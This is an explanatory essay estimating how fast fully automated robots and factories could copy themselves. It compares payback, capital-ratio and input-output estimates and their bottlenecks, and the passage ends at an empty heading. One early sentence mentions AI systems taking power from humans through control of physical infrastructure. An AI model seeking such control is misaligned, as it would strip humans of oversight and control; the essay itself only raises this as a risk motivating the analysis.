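# The industrial explosion: how fast could AI-run robots and factories copy themselves?

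## What "industrial explosion" means and where the idea came from

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, accelerating growth in physical production, which could begin once machines can do every mental and manual task that industry needs. Robots and factories would build more robots and factories, which would build still more, and the supply of human workers would no longer limit how fast production grows. Nobody has observed this yet. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly reading of twelve indicators of explosive growth, showed "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

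The fullest definition comes from Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar care about the speed of the process because of the risks. A country that led in AI and robotics could turn a fast expansion into a decisive military advantage, and many of the ways AI systems might take power from humans involve control of new physical infrastructure. Faster industry would also supply more energy and chips, and so more computing power for still more capable AI.

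### The feedback loop

Factories have made parts for other factories for two centuries without causing an industrial explosion, and the usual explanation is labour. A firm can put its profits into more machines, but people have to operate, repair and supervise them, so with a fixed workforce each new machine raises output by less than the last. Full automation would remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, describes an economy that extracts its own materials, makes the parts, assembles the robots, builds the factories and power plants, and produces the chips that run the AI controlling the robots. Such an industrial base could double many times before it reached a limit as basic as a shortage of workers.

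Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, put the difference into mathematics. They call growth "direct" when existing robots need play no part in making new ones, and "replicative" when new robots arrive in proportion to the robots already at work. Today's humanoid robots, of which they put the world total at roughly 10,000 in 2025, come from direct growth: human-run companies finance, design and build them. Replicative growth can amplify itself only if the number

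P = (r / δ) · e^(K·a)

is greater than 1. Here r is the number of new robots that each working robot accounts for in a year, δ is the fraction of robots that wear out in a year, a is the size of the robot stock in billions, and K measures how much each robot's productivity rises as the stock grows. With K at zero the condition is close to common sense. If a tenth of all robots wear out every year, each working robot has to account for more than a tenth of a new one. Zaccone and colleagues had no production data from which to estimate these quantities for robots that build robots, so the formula gives a threshold and no date.

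The self-replicating robots Davidson and Hadshar have in mind are a large array of machines spread over many factories. Some make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the array as a whole can reproduce itself. They think a single machine that assembles a copy of itself is unlikely. Carl Shulman, a researcher who was then advising the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had framed the matter in the same way in June 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to "produce another equivalent quantity of that".

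Most of the machines in the set don't need to look like people. Humanoid robots have an early advantage because engineers designed most existing equipment for people, so a robot with two arms and legs can operate it. Once builders no longer need to make room for a person, they can redesign the equipment and the robot together. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect special-purpose machines in "a huge range of forms".

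### From a podcast to a research programme

Shulman's argument started from the car industry. By his figures, manufacturers of industrial robots made hundreds of thousands of machines a year and had revenue of tens of billions of dollars, while carmakers made more than 60 million cars and had revenue of over two trillion. He told Patel that if carmakers switched to robots and produced the same mass of machinery, they could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. His arithmetic is right, since 60 million cars at a tonne and a half each weigh as much as a billion robots at 90 kilograms each. But an estimate based on mass is generous because, as Shulman granted, a kilogram of high-end robot costs more than a kilogram of car. As a precedent for the switch, he cited American civilian industry's conversion to military production in the Second World War, which took several years.

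A year later, the phrase appeared in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). One chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, lists "an industrial and economic explosion" among the consequences of AI that far exceeds human ability, and describes "self-replicating robot factories quickly covering all of the Nevada desert". Aschenbrenner wrote that the economy could grow at "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". He compared this with Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 860 years under farming, every 58 years in the age of early science and commerce, and every 15 years under modern industry. The comparison shows that growth has sped up before, but it doesn't explain why the next rate would be 30 per cent rather than 10. For that, Aschenbrenner relied on economists' growth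 models in which machines replace all labour. He also expected regulation and social resistance to hold down overall growth, and the explosion to be confined to fields where people had removed those barriers, such as military production.

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the idea its own section, as a sequel to a burst of AI-driven research. They expected it to start fairly gradually, because humans would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. In May, Davidson and Hadshar published the first piece devoted wholly to the subject. They call it a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, but others tend to omit this warning when they repeat the numbers. The most detailed work since then is Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and the technical series behind it, which uses US industrial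 accounts to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

These five authors did not form their views independently. Aschenbrenner thanks Shulman for formative discussions, Davidson's earlier modelling of AI progress grew out of Shulman's work, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their two estimation methods. Binder acknowledges at the start of *AI Industrial Takeoff* that most economists expect far less, a few percentage points of growth at best, in line with earlier general-purpose technologies.

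### How it differs from an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore design a still better one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three loops that could drive this process: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI with robots builds more chips. The software loop has the shortest delay, about three months to train a new leading model. New chip designs take many months to reach production, and new chip factories take years. The chip-building loop needs robots that can mine, transport and construct, so it is both a type of intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion in one industry.

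Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion, since AI should master mental tasks before manual ones. The mental work that matters most for AI progress covers a narrower range of tasks and takes place entirely on computers, where physical obstacles don't slow it down. It also produces documents, code and meeting notes that developers can use to train a model, whereas someone has to pay to collect data on manual work, such as how a mechanic fits a bearing.

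They also expect it to run more slowly at first. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. For robot technology, they guess that doubling takes one to four years. That guess rests on only two figures from Goldman Sachs, which estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 per cent a year after forecasting declines of 15 to 20 per cent. Their other reason, that physical production takes time, is stronger. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it is trained, but would need years to manufacture millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design. A complex factory also takes longer to build than a model takes to train.

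How long the gap lasts depends on what is holding robots back. Aschenbrenner considers robotics mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, which automated researchers would soon solve, so he expects only "a few years of delay". If he is right about the algorithms, existing robots, vehicles and machine tools would very quickly become far more useful. But there are not many of them, and better software would help much less with building millions more. Shulman, who also expected excellent control software, thought robot hands were probably the scarcest part, because they are expensive and manufacturers make very few of them.

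### Three stages, beginning with human hands

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They describe this order as likely but not inevitable, since people could decide to stop at any point.

AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs no new robots. Shulman told Patel that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their paid time looking at things and deciding what to do, rather than moving their hands. If AI took over the looking and deciding, people with no training could do the work, including those whose office work had lost its market value. Each would wear a smartphone on a headset, and an AI system would use its camera and microphone to follow the work and talk the wearer through each motion. Shulman noted that mean income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers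 in rich countries earn more than $100,000. He thought that lifting typical workers towards rich-country productivity might multiply output five or ten times, but called this a naive view because it ignores the time it would take to build tools for all those workers.

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar total from different data, as a product of three factors.

- **Better workers, about 2×.** US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. Within single firms, one study of mostly manual jobs found that a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the average. On a normal distribution that puts someone three standard deviations up, roughly the best worker in a thousand or better, at 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9.
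- **Better-run firms, about 3×.** Three papers on differences in firm productivity imply that a gain of two standard deviations would multiply output by 1.7 to 3.7. The authors stop at two because good advice cannot quickly replace a firm's poor equipment.
- **More manual workers, about 2×,** as people leave mental work.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to "about 10X". Its summary suggests that the gain could arrive within a few years.

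Multiplying the factors assumes that they are separate, but they overlap. Some firms are more productive than others partly because they employ better workers and own better machines, so the factor of three probably counts some of the factor of two again. The doubling of the manual workforce fits a rich country with many office workers better than it fits the world, where manual workers already far outnumber office workers. The calculation also covers only labour. A steelworks whose furnaces already run near capacity will not pour ten times as much steel because its crew is ten times as skilled. Tenfold is better read as an upper limit on how much guidance could raise output where labour is the constraint than as a forecast for industrial output.

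The researcher David Manheim made the opposite objection, that the estimate could be far too low. He argued that Davidson and Hadshar assume worker output is normally distributed, which rules out a fat tail, where a few workers are many times better than average. With a fat tail, he argued, AI could teach everyone to work as those few do. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that the studies he had seen mostly find normally distributed output, even with objective measures, and that strongly skewed distributions show up clearly only in fairly elite knowledge work. He allowed that the studies may miss some effects, such as a worker's influence on team morale. Davidson and Hadshar cite one study that favours Manheim, in which workers one, two and three standard deviations above average produced 2, 7 and 25 times the median in dollar terms. Todd's answer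 seems stronger for repetitive manual work, because line speed and physical strength limit what anyone can do. Construction, repair and toolmaking involve more judgement, so a fat tail could matter there.

Better guidance raises each worker's output but does not create more workers, so there is no feedback loop yet. However large the gain is, it happens only once, and growth from this source ends when people are working about as well as people can.

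In autonomous factories, robots would build more robots without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over physical tasks gradually, with humans keeping those where they have a strong comparative advantage until robots do everything better. Owners might well have the early robots make more robots first, because that would pay best. The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Doubling times could then fall well below what ordinary factories allow, the argument goes, because small things are quicker to make. Bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, and a small object has more surface for its volume through which to take in material.

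### What exactly doubles

Growth rates and doubling times are two ways to express one fact. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(gt) in t years, and it has doubled when e^(gT) = 2, so that

T = ln 2 / g.

Aschenbrenner's growth rate of 30 per cent a year equals a continuous rate of ln 1.3, or about 0.26, which gives a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

The formula can be applied to any growing quantity, and writers on the subject switch between the stock of robots, the yearly production of robots, the stock of physical capital (all durable productive equipment, from buildings to power plants) and total economic output. These can double at very different speeds. If a world has a million robots, and its factories make 10,000 in the first year and double their production every year after that, the stock does not double until the seventh year, ignoring wear. If a world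 has only 10,000 robots and makes a constant 10,000 a year, the stock doubles in the first year while production does not grow at all. Physical capital can grow much more slowly than robot production, because carmakers can convert their existing plants and multiply robot production many times before anyone adds much to the total of buildings and machines. For comparison, the world's robot stock most recently doubled in six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar.

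Total output lags furthest behind, because the automated sector starts small. Binder models this in the second part of his series, which also goes by the title *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes and so grows at a rate g, while the ordinary economy, with yearly output Y, diverts a share s of that output to it. If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

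K = (sY / g) · (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. This requires capital of κY, where κ is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Setting K equal to κY gives a first doubling after (1/g) · ln(1 + gκ/s) years. For illustration, if the sector could double every year by itself (g = 0.69), κ is 3, and 5 per cent of output is diverted (s = 0.05), the first doubling takes 5.4 years. The second takes about 19 months and the third about 15, and later doublings approach one year each.

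The four doubling times are equal only when everything grows in fixed proportion. Yearly robot production then equals the robot stock multiplied by the sum of its growth rate and its rate of wear, and capital and output stay in constant proportion to both the stock and production. An estimate that automated industry could double in a year applies to that steady state, and the wider economy could take several years to double for the first time.

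## How long the first doublings would take with today's production methods

Estimates of this steady doubling time come from three methods: calculating how soon a robot earns back its price, comparing the value of factories with their annual output, and tracing what each industry has to buy from every other. All three assume full automation but otherwise roughly today's technology.

### Robot payback

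Shulman told Patel that some of the better industrial robots cost about $50,000. A human factory worker can earn that much in a year, and a robot with a top worker's skill, working day and night, could produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. It would pay for itself within months. Davidson and Hadshar assume a robot that costs $100,000, since humanoid robots cost $30,000 to $150,000 to produce. To estimate the value of its work, they multiply a US manual wage of about $40,000 a year by three for round-the-clock work and by two for skill. The result is $240,000 a year, which gives a payback time of five months.

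Payback time is slightly longer than doubling time. If every new robot starts earning at once, earns 2.4 times its price each year, and its owner reinvests everything, the stock of robots can grow at a rate of 2.4 per year and double in ln 2 / 2.4 years, or three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar treat the two times as equal, which makes their estimate of doubling time a little too cautious.

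A much larger problem makes the estimate too fast. When Patel remarked that Shulman's figures described a financial return, Shulman agreed that the physical return would be different. A firm that expects to use a factory for ten years charges each year's robots with roughly a tenth of its cost. An industry that doubles in one year has to build a whole second factory in that year, so that year's production has to cover all of it. Capital costs per robot then rise tenfold. For a doubling time of T years they rise by a factor of 10/T, so the answer appears on both sides of the equation:

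T = (M + F · 10/T) / V.

Here F is the part of a robot's price that pays for factories and machines, M is the rest of the price, and V is the value the robot produces in a year. With Davidson and Hadshar's figures, T is 2.0 years if F is the whole $100,000 and about 1.3 years if F is only $30,000. The true value of F is hard to find because the prices of the robot's steel and motors also include part of the cost of the factories that made them.

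Davidson and Hadshar use a looser version of this argument to reach two years. They add that builders usually take one to two years to finish a factory and would have to do it in weeks to keep up with a five-month doubling. The two obstacles move their estimate to between one and two years.

They then bring the doubling time back to about one year or less by removing the pay of engineers, managers and other mental workers from the cost of a robot. They reason that if this pay is half the cost, free AI labour halves the doubling time. The equation gives a smaller gain: when the whole price is capital cost, halving it shortens the doubling time only from 2.0 to 1.4 years, because faster doubling raises the yearly charge for factories again. Shulman expected mass production, free mental labour and better designs to cut costs tenfold or more. That would offset the tenfold rise in capital costs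 and allow the robot stock to double in less than a year. But better designs are new technology, so part of the saving he expected belongs to a later stage.

### Capital and yearly value added

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a method that needs no robot price. A factory that makes machinery worth as much as its own buildings and equipment in one year could, in principle, double the stock of such capital in a year. They take US figures for 2022 from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the national accounts. Manufacturers held physical capital worth 5.4 and added value of 2.6, which gives

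5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Forethought printed both figures in billions of dollars, but they must be trillions, because the US standards agency NIST puts manufacturing's contribution to GDP that year at $2.3 trillion in 2012 prices. The error doesn't affect the ratio. The summary table in the same note also inverts both formulas, dividing yearly value by cost, but the worked examples correctly divide cost by yearly value.

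Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the doubling time because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would also cost money, but they expect night-time operation to more than make up for that. Finally, they think expert AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. They get this factor by discounting their estimate of a sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms, so it has the same weaknesses.

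They leave out two other corrections, which largely cancel. New capital can start producing before the first two years are over. With this compounding, a ratio of 2.6 to 5.4 gives growth of 0.48 per year and a doubling time of 1.4 years. Equipment also wears out, and if a tenth of it needs replacing each year, growth falls to 0.38 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

The note's main text estimates that the first robot doublings would take "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with an estimate of "on the order of a few years". The appendix cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw workers, materials and machines from a much larger economy, so their growth is better evidence of how fast one product can spread than of how fast a whole industrial base can copy itself.

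### The input-output calculation

A steelworks can't expand for long unless mines, power stations and machine builders expand too. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to track these links. As Binder explains, the US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis combines the answers. One entry might show how many dollars of electricity go into a dollar of aluminium, and another how many dollars of aluminium go into a dollar of aircraft. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project US steel needs for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

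In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised in May 2026, Binder uses the 2017 tables for 398 industries. He removes household consumption and foreign trade, so that every product has one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The list x holds each industry's yearly output. Table A records the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. Table D records the goods needed to replace worn-out equipment, and table B records the buildings and machines the industry must own. If everything grows at rate g, the economy must add gBx of new capital each year.

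With a single industry, each table is a single number and g equals (1 − A − D) / B. Suppose a dollar of capital yields $0.70 a year after the industry has paid for materials and energy, and $0.10 of that replaces wear. The other $0.60 becomes new capital, so g is 0.6 per year and the industry doubles in about 1.2 years.

With 398 industries, the balance has to hold for every product at once. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, and how large each must be to sustain it. In Binder's fast-growing economy, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Today's economy would need several years to approach that mix.

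If labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours, the von Neumann growth rate would be 0.61 per year. But most plants stand idle for much of the week. The Census Bureau surveys how much manufacturers could produce in an emergency, running day and night with normal stops for maintenance. At that level of output, each dollar of capital produces more, and the rate rises to 0.85. With no stops, it would be 1.38. Binder expects the rate for robot-run industry to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

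Results for other rich countries are similar. Using coarser data and present working hours, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with 0.54 for the United States, excluding Britain and Ireland because their data are faulty. The more detailed American calculation covers 398 industries, but the BEA reports capital stocks for only about 70 broad ones, so each narrow industry is given its group's average. This limits the calculation's precision because capital matters most to the result.

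### Adding the costs back

Binder then adds the costs that the free-labour case leaves out. Each row below includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate at present hours (per year) | Growth rate at emergency use (per year) | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips at a price | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
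| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does the work of about four full-time employees and pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion operations a second could match a human brain. On that estimate, one $425,000 installation of eight AI chips would replace about 130 workers. Robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of the resulting economy's output, so the rate barely falls.

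As a test, Binder assumed that robots cost ten times as much and that replacing each worker took ten times as much computing. The growth rate fell by about two fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rose from 0.9 to 1.5 years. That is a significant change, although his essay for general readers says that a tenfold increase would not affect growth "significantly". Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain also spans four orders of magnitude, so the requirement could be more than ten times the central figure.

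Fast growth would push miners into poorer ore deposits. Halving the metal content of ore doubles the rock they have to dig and crush for each tonne of metal, although smelting costs stay the same. Copper matters most because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, and a second copy of the world's capital would need about as much again. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times today's capital per tonne in an economy twice the present size, and 3.3 times in one ten times the present size. By then the ore would contain about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the metal sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

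Costlier metals lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy and iron is abundant. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. Still, an economy that doubles every year grows tenfold in little more than three years, so these estimates cover only the start of an industrial explosion.

Oil is a harder limit. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder attributes 500 billion of the barrels already burned to building today's capital. At that rate, the remaining oil would build three more copies of that capital, which is consistent with his statement in the main text that a fourfold economy would largely exhaust it. In the appendix, he also counts the fuel that vehicles and factories would burn during the expansion, and concludes that oil can support only about a doubling. Natural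 gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last even longer, but burning it would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

The alternative is to electrify. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied the whole grid at the costs projected for 2030, the rate at emergency use would be 0.45. With nuclear power it would be 0.50, and with solar and batteries at 2023 costs it would be 0.37. These figures may be too high, because four hours of storage doesn't last a night and Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. That ratio is reasonable for motors but too favourable for many furnaces, since burning fuel for heat wastes much less of its energy than burning it in an engine.

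The table's third row doubles the capital that mining and fossil fuel extraction need, which Binder offers as an allowance for both poorer ore and a renewable grid. But the row does not describe this fully electric economy, for which his own estimates are much lower than 0.70. Adding his construction lags to the solar-and-battery case would lower 0.45 to roughly 0.40, giving a doubling time of about 1.7 years. That agrees with Binder's later statement that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

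**Construction lags.** Steel that goes into an unfinished factory produces nothing until the factory opens. If construction takes τ years, the economy will be e^(gτ) times larger when the factory opens, so today's economy has to supply factories for a larger one. In the equation, this multiplies B by e^(gτ). A half-year lag on all capital would cut g in the one-industry example from 0.60 to about 0.47.

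Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders commit materials gradually, so a six-month average lag corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days. Longer lags reduce growth less than one might expect, because a given delay matters less when growth is slower. With a two-year lag on structures and none on equipment, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, which still means doubling in 1.4 years. When Binder gave each industry its own lag in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the overall result changed little.

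**Consumption.** Growth slows most when people consume part of what the economy makes. Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. This gives a growth rate of 0.32 a year, with a little over half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital going into growth. His August essay gives a faster estimate, with the economy doubling every 20 months when owners reinvest half. That would require a rate of about 0.83 with full reinvestment, well above the 0.59 left after accounting for lags and costlier resources.

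Reinvesting half is high by present standards. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If the owners of automated industry reinvested only a fifth of its net output, doubling would take about five years. Binder replies that people invest little today because there would be no workers to run the extra machines, and that once robots could run them, rivalry would push investment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large as the second after two years. The argument from rivalry is plausible for states in an arms race and weaker for a country without close rivals. The share reinvested also affects the doubling time more than the price of a robot does.

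### How far the methods agree

All three methods can produce a doubling time near one year, but their agreement is weaker evidence because the methods are not fully independent. Binder suggested that Davidson and Hadshar compare capital with value added, and Davidson later commented on Binder's series. Moorhouse gave feedback on the 2025 note and later interviewed Binder for Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. Both calculations based on capital also use BEA data.

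The two estimates agree less closely under the same conditions. With free labour and present working hours, manufacturing's simple ratio gives growth of about 0.38 per year after subtracting wear, while Binder's input-output tables give 0.61. Part of the gap probably comes from construction, which makes up a fifth of output in Binder's fast-growing economy and needs relatively little equipment for each dollar of work. The input-output result deserves more weight because it includes the mines, power stations and suppliers that manufacturers depend on.

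The robot payback estimate deserves the least weight because it makes the doubling time depend heavily on the price of a robot, as if robots were most of the capital the economy had to copy. At $300,000 a robot, the payback equation gives a doubling time of up to 3.5 years. Binder's tenfold test uses the same price, along with ten times the computing, but gives 1.5 years, because most of the capital in an automated economy would still be buildings and ordinary machinery.

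## What could slow the build-out or prevent it

A doubling time near one year applies to an economy that machines already run and that makes mostly machinery, metal and buildings. Before today's economy could grow that fast, AI would have to learn manual work, manufacturers would have to build millions of robots, and industry would have to shift from consumer goods to capital goods. Governments and voters would also have to allow these changes.

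### Manual work

Binder argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work humans can at a competitive cost, would lead to capable robots. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering call for spatial reasoning, physical prediction and quick control. People have also handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery through remotely controlled machines. An AI that matched these operators' abilities could do the same work. It would not need perfect hands, since amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

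An AI that can do every remote job can pilot robots, almost by definition, because piloting a robot is itself a remote job. But AI will probably master mental work first, and it is unclear how much later it will be able to pilot robots.

Perception and movement, which people find easy, have proved harder to automate than much of what people find difficult, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who deploys AI at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, cites the paradox as a reason to doubt that humanoid robots would soon follow AGI. The engineer also worries about reliability, because a robot that confuses two similar seals could cause enormous losses. Even a robot that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will complete a hundred-step repair without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time, so it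 has to notice and correct its own errors.

According to Binder, by August 2026 language models could run robot arms and fly drones, and robots trained on recordings of human operators could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) report that most buyers of humanoid robots wanted them for research or marketing, because most of the machines could do little productive work. They add that better software has often made up for weak hardware, and that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. But an industry that copies itself also needs construction, maintenance and toolmaking, which require more dexterity. Robots may therefore sell in large numbers well before they can replace the people who build and repair factories.

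### Making robots in number

Shulman's estimate that a converted car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year is based on comparing mass, but comparing floor space gives a much lower figure. Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory with a target of 10,000 robots a year, and assume it will reach about 60 per cent of that target. That works out at 0.09 robots per square foot per year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for car plants. At those rates, the plants that make 60 million cars a year could make about 54 million robots, roughly a twentieth of Shulman's figure. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so even this lower estimate relies on the company's plans. But the estimate could also be too low, because robots are much smaller than cars and a mature production line might fit more of them into the same space.

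Production today is tiny by comparison. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while Zaccone and colleagues put the world total at 10,000. Output has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because it starts from such a low base. Industrial robot arms are a mature product. Manufacturers sell about 570,000 of them a year, and production takes eight years to double.

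Precision gearboxes would run short first. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, so each major joint needs a gearbox, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. The humanoid in Epoch's parts list uses six reducers of one type and four of another. Factories worldwide make about three million of the first type and two million of the second each year, enough for at most 500,000 robots a year even if no other industry got any. Robots with dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers, since the current version of Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. But makers can increase production, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand is very strong.

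New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Wartime experience suggests how much urgency can speed up production. US fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite massive government funding.

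Denain and Rivière combine these constraints in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after many capable robots are at work. Their estimates therefore cover only the period leading up to an industrial explosion.

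A few years at Epoch's plausible rate would still produce the roughly 20 million robots that Binder's model of the transition has at work around the fourth year. Expanding the supply of energy and materials would take longer.

### Turning the economy to heavy industry

In the second part of his series, Binder models this shift with 71 industries instead of 398. A planner continuously chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more, while people consume at least as much as they do now. In the model, machinery and metals output doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

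| Working hours | Average construction lag | Share of output invested | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Present hours | none | all growth | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Emergency use | none | all growth | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Emergency use | half a year | up to 50% | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Emergency use | one year | up to 50% | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
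| Emergency use | one year | up to 30% | 6.7 years | over 3 years |

The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has most of the machine builders and steelworks it needs. Investing more than about 70 per cent of output hardly helps, since the capital-goods industries can't absorb it any faster. Reusing the old economy's assets would save a few months at most, even under generous assumptions. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people are using most of them, and houses are poorly suited to use as factories.

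Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. That is more likely to be too short than too long, because he assumes that full automation is already in place and that a planner knows from the first day which industries to expand. Real investors would have to find that out, and Binder himself expects them to bid against one another for machine tools and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. But he also notes that the shift would be smaller if companies had already automated a good deal before AGI arrived.

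### Advanced chips

The 71-industry model could also hide a shortage of one essential product. A reader of Binder's series suggested that this might be advanced chips. The reader thought a chip shortage was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but said much would depend on whether massively increased spending could make up for the industry's complexity and long lead times. The reader added that chips might delay the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that grouping chips into a broader industry category might conceal the problem.

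A part with no substitute can stop a production line even if it accounts for a small share of total cost. Building capacity ahead of demand is possible but difficult. If the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to build, the factories begun today have to serve an economy eight times as large. Chip capacity under construction must therefore be about seven times the capacity in operation.

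The Samsung engineer doubts that anything close to this could happen soon. A leading chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It depends on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Processing a wafer can take months, and engineers have usually needed one to two years of trial runs to get most of the chips on each wafer to work. Even with AGI and humanoid robots, the engineer expects growth in advanced chip capacity to rise only from 14 per cent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent over the next two to three years. That would shorten the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four. The essay calls this forecast "ultimately a guess". It also gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The forecast covers too short a period to show what would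 happen once robots were building the factories that make lenses and lithography machines.

Specialists disagree about what holds chipmaking back. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled workers will probably limit expansion over the next decade, though they consider a large increase plausible. Full automation would remove that limit. A Samsung engineer thinks companies could train technicians fairly quickly, and that the real limits are equipment and physical processes, which robots would help less with. The industry has plenty of money. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, one year of revenue at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, almost matched 25 years of research and capital spending by the five largest makers of chip equipment.

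By a rough calculation, chips might start to limit growth only after several doublings, as the reader suggested. At Binder's price of $275,000 for a server with eight AI chips, Nvidia's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion corresponds to roughly 700,000 servers. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power that matches a human brain, each server could run about 30 robots, so one year's chips could run some 20 million if they were used for nothing else. Binder's model reaches that number around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, which would take at least ten times as many chips. The limit could come much sooner if each robot needed 100 times the central estimate, because the same chips would then run only about 200,000.

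### Tasks that stay human

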